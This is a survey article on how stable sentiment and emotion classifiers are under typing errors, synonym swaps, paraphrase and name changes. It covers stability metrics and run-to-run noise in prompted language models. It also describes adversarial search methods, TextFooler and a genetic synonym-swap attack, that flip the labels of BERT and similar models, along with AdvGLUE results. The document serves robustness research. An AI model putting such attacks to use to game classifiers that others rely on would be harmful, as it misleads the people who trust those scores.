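# How stable sentiment and emotion classifiers are under small edits, paraphrase and changes of syntax

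## What the classifiers output and what a stable output means

Sentiment analysis is the automatic rating of how positive or negative a text is. Emotion classification identifies the feelings a text expresses, such as joy, anger or fear. Companies run these programs on product reviews and complaints, economists run them on transcripts of earnings calls, and literary scholars use them to trace how sentiment changes over the course of a novel. The oldest tools look words up in a dictionary of scores. Newer systems are mostly either fine-tuned classifiers, which are neural networks trained on texts labeled by people, or prompted language models, which are general-purpose systems such as GPT or Claude that are given the text and an instruction to rate it.

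People who use these classifiers tend to assume that two texts with nearly the same meaning will get nearly the same result. Before testing that assumption in experiments, we have to define what the output is and which texts count as similar, and both are harder to define than they look.

### Labels, probabilities and scores

The simplest output is a label, one category from a fixed list, usually positive, neutral or negative. Emotion classifiers have longer lists and often return several labels at once, since a text can be both sad and angry. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in more than 30 languages in which systems had to mark each of six emotions as present or absent in a text. In a separate track, they rated the intensity of each emotion from 0 to 3.

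Other systems return a position on one or more scales. Psychologists often describe feeling by its valence, which runs from negative to positive, and its arousal, which runs from sluggish to excited. A gloomy text and a furious one can have the same valence but very different arousal. *SemEval-2026 Task 3* (Yu, Becker and colleagues, 2026) defines both as real numbers from 1 to 9, with 5 as the midpoint, and takes the average of five annotators' ratings as the correct value. Each score applies to one aspect of the text, because a review can praise the food and criticize the service.

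A prompted language model writes its score as text. The prompt in *NCL-BU at SemEval-2026 Task 3* (2026), for instance, specifies the form 7.50#6.80 for valence and arousal and includes six worked examples, one of which rates "i love this macbook" at 7.10 and 6.90. Such scores depend partly on which model produces them. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), Boustanifar and Mansouri had seven companies' models rate the same 1,946 earnings calls with identical prompts. The models ranked the calls similarly for sentiment, with an average correlation of 0.85, the highest of thirteen measures, but about a quarter of the variation in the sentiment scores came from the choice of model or from one model's peculiar response to one transcript. A shift of 0.1 in one model's score is therefore not equivalent to a shift of 0.1 in another's. The models also reported their confidence in each score,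 but agreement did not improve when Boustanifar and Mansouri kept only the cases in which both models of a pair reported high confidence.

Then there is the class probability, which causes the most confusion. Inside a fine-tuned classifier each category i gets a raw number zᵢ, and a function with the name softmax turns these into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Raw numbers of 2, 0 and −1 for positive, neutral and negative give probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The 0.84 is the probability that positive is the right category, not a measure of how strong the feeling is. Nearly every reader would call "the soup was a little too salty" negative, so a good classifier should give negative a probability close to 1, even though the complaint is mild. "The acting was magnificent and the script an insult" expresses strong feelings, but a good classifier should split the probability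 between positive and negative. Softmax outputs also tend to be overconfident, as *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification* (2022) notes, which pushes the probabilities for both mild and strong texts towards 0 or 1.

Human readers also partly separate how strong an emotion is from how sure they are that it is there. Troiano, Padó and Klinger (2021), in *Emotion Ratings*, asked three annotators whether each of 700 sentences was emotional, how strong the emotion was, and how sure they were. On the 304 sentences that all three called emotional, strength and sureness correlated at 0.50, 0.58 and 0.64 for the three annotators. A number of sentences combined the weakest emotion with full confidence, but none combined the strongest emotion with the lowest confidence. So a classifier's probability carries some information about intensity, but it is a poor guide when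 a feeling is weak but unmistakable.

*Five Psycholinguistic Characteristics for Better Interaction with Users* (2020) suggests that class probability might measure emotional intensity, because in over 94% of test cases the probability of "not emotional" was between 85% and 99% for easy unemotional posts and between 40% and 60% for difficult ones. This is good evidence that the probability reflects difficulty, but it doesn't show whether, among plainly emotional posts, the more intense ones get a higher probability.

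Converting a classifier's probabilities to scores can also add instability. Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts*, describe a common rule that scores a text +p if its most probable label is positive, −p if it is negative and 0 if it is neutral, where p is that label's probability. They found that the resulting scores bunch at zero and at the two extremes, and they propose scoring by a direction in embedding space (the space of numerical vectors in which a model represents texts) instead. The rule itself causes part of the bunching. The most probable of three labels always has a probability of at least one third, so no text can score between 0 and 0.33 in either direction. Under this rule, a text with probabilities of 0.49 for positive, 0.50 for neutral and 0.01 for negative scores 0. If 0.01 moves from neutral to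 positive, the score jumps to +0.50. Subtracting the probability of negative from that of positive would instead give 0.48 before the change and 0.49 after it.

If a prompted model returns only labels, one can ask it the same question many times and count the answers. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* with four models, 40 answers per text and a list of 27 emotions plus neutral. They measured the divergence between the models' label shares and those of human annotators on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The prompted models scored between 0.45 and 0.59, and a classifier fine-tuned on the same kind of data scored 0.30. A "0.6 for anger" may therefore be a softmax output, a share of repeated answers or a share of annotators, which are different quantities.

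### Kinds of perturbation

A character edit turns "The waiter was very helpful" into "The waiter was very helpfull." A word edit replaces, inserts or deletes a word, as in "The waiter was extremely helpful." A name swap changes only the name, as from "Anna was very helpful" to "Fatima was very helpful." A change of syntax keeps the main words but rebuilds the grammar around them, as in "It was the waiter who was very helpful." A full paraphrase may keep none of the original words, as in "Our server went out of his way for us." With prompted models, one can also keep the text the same and change the instruction, for example by asking for a score from 1 to 10 instead of 0 to 1. This last change alters the measuring instrument, and *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats it as the counterpart of giving people two forms of the same questionnaire.

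Whether an edit preserves meaning depends on the type of output. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, illustrate metamorphic relations (rules about how the outputs for related inputs should compare) with a change from "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent", after which the label should stay the same. That is reasonable for a label, but a graded score should change, since "excellent" is stronger praise.

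Experiments also differ in how they choose the edit. Some draw edits at random and average over them, which estimates the effect of ordinary typing errors or rewording. Others search for the edit that does the most damage, usually by trying many candidates and building on whichever changed the output most. For example, if a text has 20 words with five acceptable synonyms each, there are 100 ways to replace a single word. If one of the 100 changes the label, a random replacement changes it 1% of the time, while an exhaustive search always finds the change. If any combination of replacements is allowed, there are 6²⁰ variants, or about 3.7 million billion. A search can try only a tiny fraction of these, so failing to find one that changes the label is weak evidence that no such variant exists.

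Whether to test random edits or search for edits that change the output depends on how the classifier is used. Random edits matter to a firm that averages a million reviews. The search is the realistic test when an author benefits from a better score and can try drafts on the classifier. A result from one approach cannot be compared with a result from the other to show that one model is more stable.

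### Local stability, and the distance it needs

For a graded score there is a natural way to state the requirement. Write f(x) for the score of a text x, and d(x, x′) for the distance between x and a second text x′. The score has local stability if, for every pair of nearby texts,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

where L is a fixed number. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Suppose that scores and distances both run from 0 to 1 and that L is 2. Two texts at a distance of 0.05 may then differ in score by 0.10 at most. If L is 20, the same two texts may differ by the whole length of the scale, and the condition forbids nothing at that distance. It is no use, then, to say that a classifier meets the condition for some L or other; the size of L is the whole content of the claim.

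The same inequality appears in work on fairness. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposes that a fair classifier treats similar individuals similarly, and writes this as D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y). Here x and y are people, such as applicants for credit, M assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes, and D is the distance between two distributions. The factor L is missing because it can be folded into d. One of the paper's choices for D is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. With two outcomes, this is |p − q|, where p and q are the two people's probabilities of the first outcome. So a sentiment classifier that returns a probability of "positive" satisfies the fairness condition exactly when the inequality above holds for all pairs with L = 1. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) restates the condition for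 a scoring function with values from −1 to 1 and allows a small slack τ, so the score shift may reach d(x, x′) + τ. Such slack is sensible for language models, whose scores can differ slightly at distance zero.

Dwork and colleagues point out that a classifier which gives everyone the same distribution always passes. A program that returned 0.5 for every text would have perfect local stability but be useless. Weaker versions may well occur in practice. Inoshita and colleagues had models rate valence, arousal and dominance (how in control the writer seems) on scales from 1 to 5. Of the four prompted models, Qwen3-8B had the smallest average error, 0.41, but also the weakest correlation with human valence ratings, 0.49 against 0.67 for GPT-5.4-mini. Ratings that stay close to the middle of the scale would produce this pattern and would also look stable. A stability test therefore has to be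 paired with a test of whether the score changes when it should.

The harder problem is d. Dwork and colleagues count the justification of a distance among the most challenging parts of their framework, and for texts it is at least as hard. The easiest distance to compute is edit distance, the number of characters or words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Compare two pairs:

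- "I would recommend this hotel" and "I would not recommend this hotel" are one word apart.
- "The staff could not have been kinder" and "Everyone who worked there treated us wonderfully" are seven words apart, and every word differs.

On a scale from −1 to 1, a good classifier might give the first pair 0.7 and −0.7. These scores differ by 1.4 at an edit distance of 1, so L must be at least 1.4. But with L at 1.4, the scores of the second pair, at distance 7, may differ by 9.8 on a scale that is only 2 wide. A smaller L would count the correct response to "not" as instability, while an L large enough to allow that response puts no limit on how much scores can differ between paraphrases as far apart as the second pair.

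Semantic distance, the distance between two texts in meaning, ranks the pairs correctly, with the hotel sentences far apart and the staff sentences close together. People can rate this distance for a sample of pairs, but that is expensive. A separate model can measure it for millions of pairs, typically by turning each text into a vector and comparing the vectors' directions, but the test then depends on that model's accuracy. A model insensitive to "not" would rate the hotel sentences as close in meaning. A classifier with the same flaw would give both sentences the same score and pass the test, even though it was wrong about one of them.

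Meaning is also broader than sentiment. "The film was superb and ran for two hours" differs in content from "The film was superb and ran for three hours", but one would expect both to get much the same score. Perhaps, then, d should be the difference between the scores that human readers would give. This is the cleanest choice in principle. It also makes local stability with L = 1 a consequence of accuracy, since a classifier that always matched the readers would satisfy it. The idea is useful because one can check it without knowing the readers' scores. If readers would rate two texts the same and the classifier's scores differ by s, at least one of the classifier's scores is off by s/2 or more.

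### Four measures and five sentence pairs

Most experiments do not estimate L. They report one or more of four simpler measures. The flip rate is the share of texts whose label changes after a perturbation. The accuracy drop is the share of correct labels before the perturbation minus the share after it. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which a search finds a perturbation that changes the label. The mean score shift is the average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all pairs. (Work on name changes has its own variants, score deviation and score range.)

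The following figures are invented. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the label is positive at 0.50 or above. Each edit changes or deletes one word, and human readers would give both versions the same label. The last column shows the result of a search over other edits that preserve meaning. It gives the score closest to the wrong end of the scale that the search could reach. The search skips the fourth text because the classifier mislabelled the original.

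| Original and edit | Human label | Before | After | Shift | After search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stay was pleasant (nice) enough. | positive | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| A wonderful film (movie) from start to finish. | positive | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| The soup was cold and the bread was (deleted) stale. | negative | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| I can't (cannot) complain about the service. | positive | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 | none |
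| The battery died within (inside) a week. | negative | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.41 |

The edits change the labels of the hotel stay and the service, so the flip rate is 2 out of 5, or 40%. Accuracy is 4 out of 5 both before and after the edits, a drop of zero, because the label of the hotel stay becomes wrong and the label of the service becomes right. The search flips two of the four texts that the classifier originally had right, the hotel stay and the film, so the attack success rate is 50%. The score shifts add up to 0.54, so the mean score shift is 0.108.

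The same small table gives 40%, zero, 50% or 0.108, depending on the measure, and a paper that reported only the accuracy drop would have described the classifier as unaffected. The mean shift comes mostly from the film review, which accounts for 0.35 of the total 0.54. Without it, the mean would be under 0.05. Every edit here has a word distance of 1, so the film review also shows that L is at least 0.35 on that distance. A sample can only give a lower bound on L, since an untested pair might give a higher value.

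Swapping in a synonym moved the film review's score from near certainty to lukewarm, but its label stayed the same. The score for the hotel stay moved by only 0.04, and its label changed. On average, scores moved by 0.07 for the two texts whose labels flipped and by 0.13 for the three whose labels did not. These numbers are invented, but whenever a label is set by a cutoff on a continuous score, a small change in the score can flip it. Imagine 101 texts running from a savage review to a rapturous one, each slightly warmer than the last, with scores of 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00. The score rises evenly, yet the label changes between 0.49 and 0.50. With finer steps, the label would still flip, but between two texts with even closer scores.

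Label flips alone cannot show that a score is unstable. If no edit moves the score by more than s, only texts that score within about s of the cut can flip, so the flip rate depends heavily on how many such texts the test set holds. A steady score can therefore produce more flips on lukewarm reviews than an erratic score produces on strongly positive or negative ones. Human labels can also flip after a small change near a cutoff. Under the rule of Muhammad and colleagues, an emotion counts as present if at least two annotators rate it 1 or higher and the mean rating exceeds 0.5. Ratings of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.4, so the emotion is absent. If one annotator moves from 1 to 2, the mean is 0.6 and the emotion is present.

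Dwork and colleagues avoid the jump by letting the classifier draw its outcome at random. A classifier that answered "positive" with probability 0.52 for one text and 0.48 for the other would treat the two almost alike, with a difference of 0.04 between the distributions. If it always chose the more likely label, the same small difference would give the two texts opposite labels. Few people would want a sentiment classifier to draw its labels at random, but the comparison shows that the jump comes from applying a cutoff to the score, not from the score itself.

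All this assumes that the label comes from the score, which may not be true of a prompted model. In *An Overview of Model Uncertainty and Variability in LLM-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2025) asked Mixtral 8x22B for a number in one prompt and a label in another, for the same restaurant reviews. Some reviews labelled "negative" had fairly high scores, and some labelled "positive" had low ones. No single cutoff score separates the labels in such a system, so one has to test the two outputs separately.

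### The same text twice

So far f(x) has been one number, but a prompted model may return different numbers for the same text. Anyone who doesn't measure this run-to-run variation will mistake it for an effect of the edit. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues had GPT-4o score a single restaurant review 100 times on a scale from 0 to 1, and the scores ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. If someone had scored that review once before and once after changing a comma, the two scores could differ by as much as 0.3 even if the comma had no effect.

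That was a single review, picked as an illustration, and other data show much less variation. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), three independent runs over 11,020 texts gave the same rating in 87% of pairwise comparisons and a rating within one point in 99.9%. The two findings could both hold if ratings are stable for most texts and vary for a few ambiguous ones. Even so, we can't assume that a noise figure measured on one model and set of texts applies to another.

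The obvious source of variation is sampling. A language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each one. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, but the output is still not quite repeatable. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a sum. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, following work at Thinking Machines Lab, that this order can depend on which other users' requests the server processes in the same batch. The differences are tiny, but they can change the chosen token when the top two are nearly tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes.

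To measure this, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran four open models on several kinds of chip, varied the batch size and the other prompts in the batch, and recorded how much each token's probability changed. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. For a score that the model writes out, the effect is much like that of the cut at 0.50. If "0.5" and "0.6" are almost equally probable, a rounding difference decides which one the model writes, and the score changes by a tenth of the scale. An average of the candidate scores, weighted by their probabilities, would barely change.

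Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* that comparing one output from before an edit with one from after it cannot separate the edit's effect from random variation, since each output is a single draw from a distribution. Their method draws several outputs for each version of the input. It measures how much the outputs for the original differ from one another, which is the spread without any edit, and how much they differ from the outputs for the edited version. To judge whether the second spread differs from the first by more than chance, it shuffles all the outputs between the two groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones.

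They designed this for free text, but for numerical scores the correction is simple algebra. Let the original text's scores have mean μ and variance σ², and the edited text's scores have mean μ′ and variance σ′². The average squared difference between one run of each is (μ − μ′)² + σ² + σ′², so subtracting the two variances leaves the squared effect of the edit. Suppose both texts' scores have a standard deviation of 0.08 across runs. If the noise follows a bell curve, two runs of the same unedited text will differ by about 0.09 on average, so an experiment with one run per text would show a mean score shift of about 0.09 even for an edit that did nothing. If the typical difference across the edit (the square root of the average squared difference) is 0.15, then 0.0225 − 0.0128 = 0.0097, and the edit itself accounts for a shift of about 0.10. Subtracting the absolute shifts, 0.15 − 0.09,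 would give 0.06, which is too low.

Each repeated run must generate a new response. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* warns that some services store a response and return it for an identical query, which makes the variation between runs appear to be zero. Every difference after an edit then appears to be caused by the edit.

Noise does the most harm when an experiment searches many edits for one that changes the label. Suppose a label changes by chance in 2% of runs, and a search tries 100 edits that have no effect. The probability that at least one seems to succeed is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. An attack success rate from a noisy model therefore means little unless the experimenters reran each successful edit several times and the original text equally often.

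## Typing errors and swapped words

The best-known evidence that sentiment classifiers are fragile comes from 2018 and 2019, when researchers wrote programs that replace words in film reviews with synonyms until the predicted label changes. Those classifiers are now obsolete, but later benchmarks still use the methods.

### Searching for a synonym that flips the label

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, attacked a neural network trained on reviews from the film site IMDB. The network classified one review, which complained of terrible acting, a terrible plot and a terrible choice of actors, as negative with a probability of 78%. The attack program replaced the three uses of "terrible" with "horrific", "horrific" and "horrifying", although "horrific" is if anything harsher than "terrible". It also swapped two other words, including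 "kids", which became "youngsters". The network then classified the review as positive. Since there are only two labels, the probability of "positive" rose from 22% to 59.8%, a score shift of 0.38.

The search is modelled on breeding. The program picks a word at random, favouring words with many close synonyms, and looks up its eight nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors adjusted so that neighbours are synonyms. It keeps the four that best fit the surrounding words according to a language model, and inserts the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label. It makes sixty variants this way. In each round it keeps the best variant and replaces the rest. To make each replacement, it pairs two promising variants, takes each word from one or the other, and then swaps one more word. The attack fails if it has not succeeded after 20 rounds, or if it would have to change more than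 a fifth of the words.

The attack succeeded on 97% of 1,000 reviews that the network had labelled correctly, changing 14.7% of the words on average. A simpler program that kept adding swaps to a single variant succeeded on only 52% and changed 19% of the words.

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, replaced the random choice of words with a ranking. Their program, TextFooler, deletes each word in turn and records how far the classifier's probability for the correct label falls:

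I(w) = F(X) − F(X without w)

Here X is the text and F is the probability of the correct label. If deleting a word changes the predicted label, the program adds the rise in the new label's probability to the fall in F, which doubles the result when there are only two labels. Suppose deleting "dull" from a review lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.90 to 0.40, while deleting "film" lowers it to 0.88. Then "dull" has an importance of 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00, and "film" has an importance of 0.02.

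TextFooler starts with the most important word, skipping function words such as "the". It collects up to 50 synonyms, discards those that are a different part of speech, and tries each of the others in the sentence. A separate model estimates how much each substitution changes the sentence's meaning, and TextFooler rejects those that change it too much. If any of the remaining synonyms change the label, it uses the one with the smallest estimated change in meaning and stops. Otherwise, it uses the synonym that most lowers the probability of the correct label and moves on to the next word.

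Jin and colleagues ran this on 1,000 texts from each dataset against a convolutional network, an LSTM (a network that reads a text word by word) and BERT (a larger model pre-trained on general text). The results on film reviews were as follows.

| Texts | Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | Convolutional network | 78.0% | 2.8% | 14.3% |
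| Single sentences | LSTM | 80.7% | 3.1% | 14.9% |
| Single sentences | BERT | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| Full IMDB reviews | Convolutional network | 89.2% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Full IMDB reviews | LSTM | 89.8% | 0.3% | 5.1% |
| Full IMDB reviews | BERT | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |

For BERT, these figures correspond to an attack success rate of about 87% on single sentences and 85% on full reviews. The sentences average 20 words and the reviews 215, so TextFooler changed about three words in a typical sentence and about thirteen in a typical review.

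Most of the damage comes from the choice of which words to change. When Jin and colleagues had TextFooler change the same share of words in the single sentences, but at random positions, BERT's accuracy fell to 68.3% instead of 11.5%. Random noise would lower accuracy even less, because TextFooler still searched for the most damaging synonym at each position.

### Whether the edits kept the meaning

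These results count as instability only if human readers would give the edited text the same label as the original. Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 edited reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the volunteers' labels matched the original sentiment. Jin and colleagues had two judges label single sentences and their edited versions, and the labels agreed 92% of the time. Even if the edits caused every mismatch in the first experiment, about 90% of the attacked reviews (0.97 × 0.923) would still have kept their sentiment for readers while getting a wrong label from the network, so imperfect edits cannot account for the result.

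A test that Jin and colleagues ran for another purpose also provides indirect evidence. They took the IMDB reviews they had edited to fool one classifier and tested the other classifiers on them. BERT correctly labelled 87.9% of the reviews edited to fool the LSTM, not much below its 90.9% on unedited reviews. If the edits had turned praise into criticism, BERT should have changed its labels too, so the edits mostly exploit peculiarities of one classifier.

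It is less certain that the edits preserved the whole meaning. Alzantot and colleagues also asked their volunteers to compare each edited review with its original on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, which they describe as a small perceived difference, though it is only slightly below the scale's midpoint of 2.5. The judges in the TextFooler experiment gave more favorable ratings, averaging 0.91 on a scale where "similar" counted as 1, "ambiguous" as 0.5 and "dissimilar" as 0.

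Small changes in meaning matter more for a graded score than for a label. In a sentence about a film's characters, one of TextFooler's edits turns "contrived situations" into "engineered circumstances". "Engineered" carries little of the criticism in "contrived", so readers might well find the edited sentence a little less negative, though still negative, and a check on labels would not reveal that. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that labels changed when they should have stayed the same, but weaker evidence about how much a graded score should have moved. Both papers also count changed labels, not score shifts.

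Automatic synonyms can also be much worse than these. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, showed 20 readers texts in which a program had deleted words, replaced words with dictionary synonyms, added or removed negations, or scrambled the word order. Of these texts, 39% still made sense and fit their original label, 12% made sense but needed a new label, and 49% no longer made sense. These figures pool all four kinds of edit, and negation and scrambling are especially likely to change or destroy the meaning, so the figures don't contradict the 92% found for TextFooler, which filters its synonyms. But they do show that an edit doesn't necessarily preserve meaning just because a program took the new word from a thesaurus.

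### Random mistakes

In their main experiment, Moradi and Samwald edited the test texts at random, with no attacker choosing the edits, and measured how far the accuracy of four models fell. The sentiment data came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains sentences from film reviews. Accuracy without edits was 92.2% for BERT, 94.0% for RoBERTa, 93.1% for XLNet and 87.6% for ELMo. The table gives the drop in percentage points with at most one edit per text.

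| Edit | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a letter | 15.1 | 14.7 | 14.8 | 7.9 |
| Delete a letter | 16.6 | 17.2 | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| Replace a letter with a keyboard neighbour | 16.7 | 18.9 | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Swap two adjacent letters | 13.9 | 17.8 | 19.3 | 9.5 |
| Double a letter | 14.3 | 14.7 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| Use a common misspelling | 30.2 | 30.0 | 27.5 | 23.5 |
| Switch upper and lower case | 15.5 | 15.7 | 14.2 | 8.5 |
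| Delete a word | 18.5 | 19.5 | 18.4 | 15.6 |
| Repeat a word | 4.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| Replace with a synonym | 24.7 | 19.8 | 19.0 | 14.5 |
| Add or remove a negation | 7.6 | 10.1 | 10.8 | 12.2 |
| Confuse singular and plural verbs | 4.0 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Change the tense | 2.1 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Scramble neighbouring words | 15.8 | 16.5 | 9.3 | 21.7 |

Mistakes of grammar cost little, while misspellings cost a lot. This is not because the misspelled texts were hard to read. In a separate part of the reader study, which covered the letter edits, repeated words and changes of verb form, readers found that 94% of the texts were understandable and kept their meaning. For deletions, synonyms and negations, Moradi and Samwald went through the edited texts by hand, corrected labels, and threw out unusable cases until they had 200 texts of each kind. The drop of about 20 points for synonyms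 is therefore not simply a result of bad synonyms. With 200 texts, though, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. (The negation row measures something else, since the correct label may itself change.)

Scrambling hurts XLNet least, plausibly because it learned to predict words in many different orders during training. ELMo builds its representation of each word from the letters, which Moradi and Samwald think protects it from typing errors. But ELMo also starts from a lower accuracy, and after most of the letter edits all four models score between about 74% and 81%.

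The paper describes the data as having five classes, from very negative to very positive, but accuracies of 88% to 94% are what one would expect from the easier two-class version. The difference matters because labelling a "positive" text "very positive" is an error only in the five-class version.

The other puzzle is that RoBERTa loses 18.4 points on average with one letter-level edit per text, but only 21.9 with up to four. If each typing error had an independent chance of causing a wrong label, four would cause a much larger drop. Perhaps some texts lie so close to the boundary between labels that any error changes their label, while the others are hard to change. Or perhaps something else common to all the altered texts caused part of the drop. One could test this by putting the texts through the same procedure without edits.

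Until someone settles this, I would trust the ranking of the edits more than the size of the drops. A single wrong letter reduced BERT's performance here about as much as three damaging synonyms at random positions did in the TextFooler experiment, which also used short film-review sentences. The two experiments used different sizes of BERT and different test sets, but the drop for one letter still looks surprisingly large.

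### Language models on AdvGLUE

AdvGLUE is a fixed test built from attacks of this kind. It contains altered versions of texts from GLUE, a set of standard language tasks. GLUE's sentiment task, SST-2, is the two-class version of the Stanford film-review data. Programs altered words or whole sentences in some texts, and people altered others by hand. A successor, AdvGLUE++, uses automatic attacks, including TextFooler and TextBugger, which misspells words as well as replacing them.

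A fixed test takes little compute to run and uses the same texts for every model. But its edits were effective against other models, and the TextFooler results suggest that many such edits fail on a new one. A good result on AdvGLUE therefore doesn't show how well a model would handle edits found by a new search against that model.

Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, measured how much accuracy several open language models lost between SST-2 and its AdvGLUE++ version. Qwen2.5 lost 21.9 points with 7 billion parameters and 26.2 with 14 billion. The chat versions of Llama 2 lost 22.1 points with 7 billion parameters and 41.6 with 13 billion. On a two-class task, a loss of 41.6 points leaves an accuracy of at most 58.4%, not far above guessing. After further training on programming, the larger chat model lost 50.4 points. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and Qwen2.5 from 2024, so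 these numbers are a poor guide to the much stronger models of late 2026.

These losses are also hard to interpret because they are given without the accuracies before and after the edits. The base version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which was not trained to follow instructions, lost only 0.14 points. It may be very stable, or it may have been guessing, since a model that guesses gets about half the texts right with or without edits. The same doubt applies to the finding that compression makes models more robust. When Asante and colleagues compressed the smaller Qwen2.5 heavily, its loss fell from 21.9 points to 0.015. They attribute this to the mathematical properties of the compressed model. But when they compressed a Llama 2 model by the same method and to the same degree, its accuracy on two-choice ethics questions without worked examples fell from 53% to 13%. A model this impaired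 may also have little accuracy left to lose on sentiment.

### Stated confidence

Accuracy depends only on the label. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, looked at a number as well. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B label a little over 130 SST-2 reviews and their AdvGLUE versions, and state how confident they were in each answer. They used four ways of asking. The average confidence never fell by more than 5 points. The results for GPT-3.5 were:

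| Way of asking | Average confidence | Accuracy | Texts affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 92.7 → 90.4 | 100% → 86.3% | 45.0% |
| Reason first | 93.5 → 89.7 | 100% → 87.0% | 39.7% |
| Rate each step of the reasoning | 90.3 → 85.6 | 100% → 86.3% | 75.6% |
| Average several sampled answers | 94.6 → 90.7 | 100% → 85.5% | 64.1% |

The results for Llama 3 8B are less informative because, with three of the four ways of prompting it, the model labelled only 44% to 52% of the unaltered reviews correctly, which is no better than chance.

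The small drops Obadinma and Zhu report are differences between two averages, which can hide larger changes in the individual numbers a language model gives after word edits, because rises and falls cancel out. If confidence rose by 20 points for half the texts and fell by 20 for the other half, the averages would be identical, while the mean score shift would be 20. Across both models, between 40% and 98% of texts were affected, so many individual numbers did change. Some of that change may be run-to-run variation, particularly with the sampled answers.

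Confidence in a label is also different from a sentiment score, and it can barely change when the score changes a lot. Suppose GPT-3.5 calls a review positive with a confidence of 93, then calls the edited version negative with a confidence of 90. Its confidence has fallen by only 3 points, but on a scale from −100 (certainly negative) to +100 (certainly positive), its answer has moved 183 points, from +93 to −90. When GPT-3.5 answered directly, 13.7% of its labels became wrong. If its confidence in those answers was about average, they alone would produce a mean shift of about 25 points on that scale, while average confidence fell by only 2.3. A user who sees such steady confidence gets almost no warning that the label has flipped.

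The AdvGLUE edits were also meant to change labels, not confidence. Obadinma and Zhu searched for edits that lower a model's stated confidence, though on question-answering tasks rather than sentiment. With GPT-4o, a search that misspelled or replaced words lowered average confidence by only 6.6 points, but it lowered confidence on 47% of the questions, by an average of about 12 points on those.

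## Changing only the name of a person

Swapping one ordinary first name for another avoids a weakness of synonym swaps, which can slightly change how positive or negative a text is. "Amanda feels furious" and "Ebony feels furious" have the same grammar and the same emotion word, and a reader who knows neither woman has no reason to think one is angrier than the other. The two sentences express almost the same sentiment, so a locally stable classifier should give them nearly the same score. Apart from any run-to-run variation, most of a larger difference must come from the name.

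### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) introduced a test set based on this idea, the Equity Evaluation Corpus, with 8,640 short sentences built from eleven templates. Seven templates include an emotion word, as in "The conversation with Amanda was heartbreaking", and four are neutral, as in "I saw Amanda in the market." Each sentence refers to a person by one of 40 first names, half of them common among African Americans and half among European Americans, or by one of 20 phrases such as "my sister" and "my brother".

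The systems came from a competition in which 50 teams scored tweets from 0 to 1, either for valence or for the intensity of anger, fear, joy or sadness. The organizers gave the teams the corpus as a second test set and revealed its purpose only afterwards. The teams produced 219 sets of scores, called submissions.

For gender, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared each female phrase with its male counterpart, and the average score for the 20 female names with the average for the 20 male names. Doing this for every combination of template and emotion word gave 1,584 comparisons per submission. For race, they compared only the averages for the two groups of 20 names, which gave 144 comparisons per submission. They used a t-test to check whether each submission's mean difference was too large to be due to chance, with a strict threshold because they ran 438 tests. The table shows how many submissions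 gave consistently higher scores to one group.

| Score | Submissions | Higher for women | Higher for men | No consistent gender difference | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names | No consistent race difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 21 | 13 | 12 | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 46 | 12 | 23 | 11 | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Joy | 45 | 25 | 8 | 12 | 7 | 30 | 8 |
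| Sadness | 46 | 18 | 16 | 12 | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Valence | 36 | 22 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 29 | 3 |

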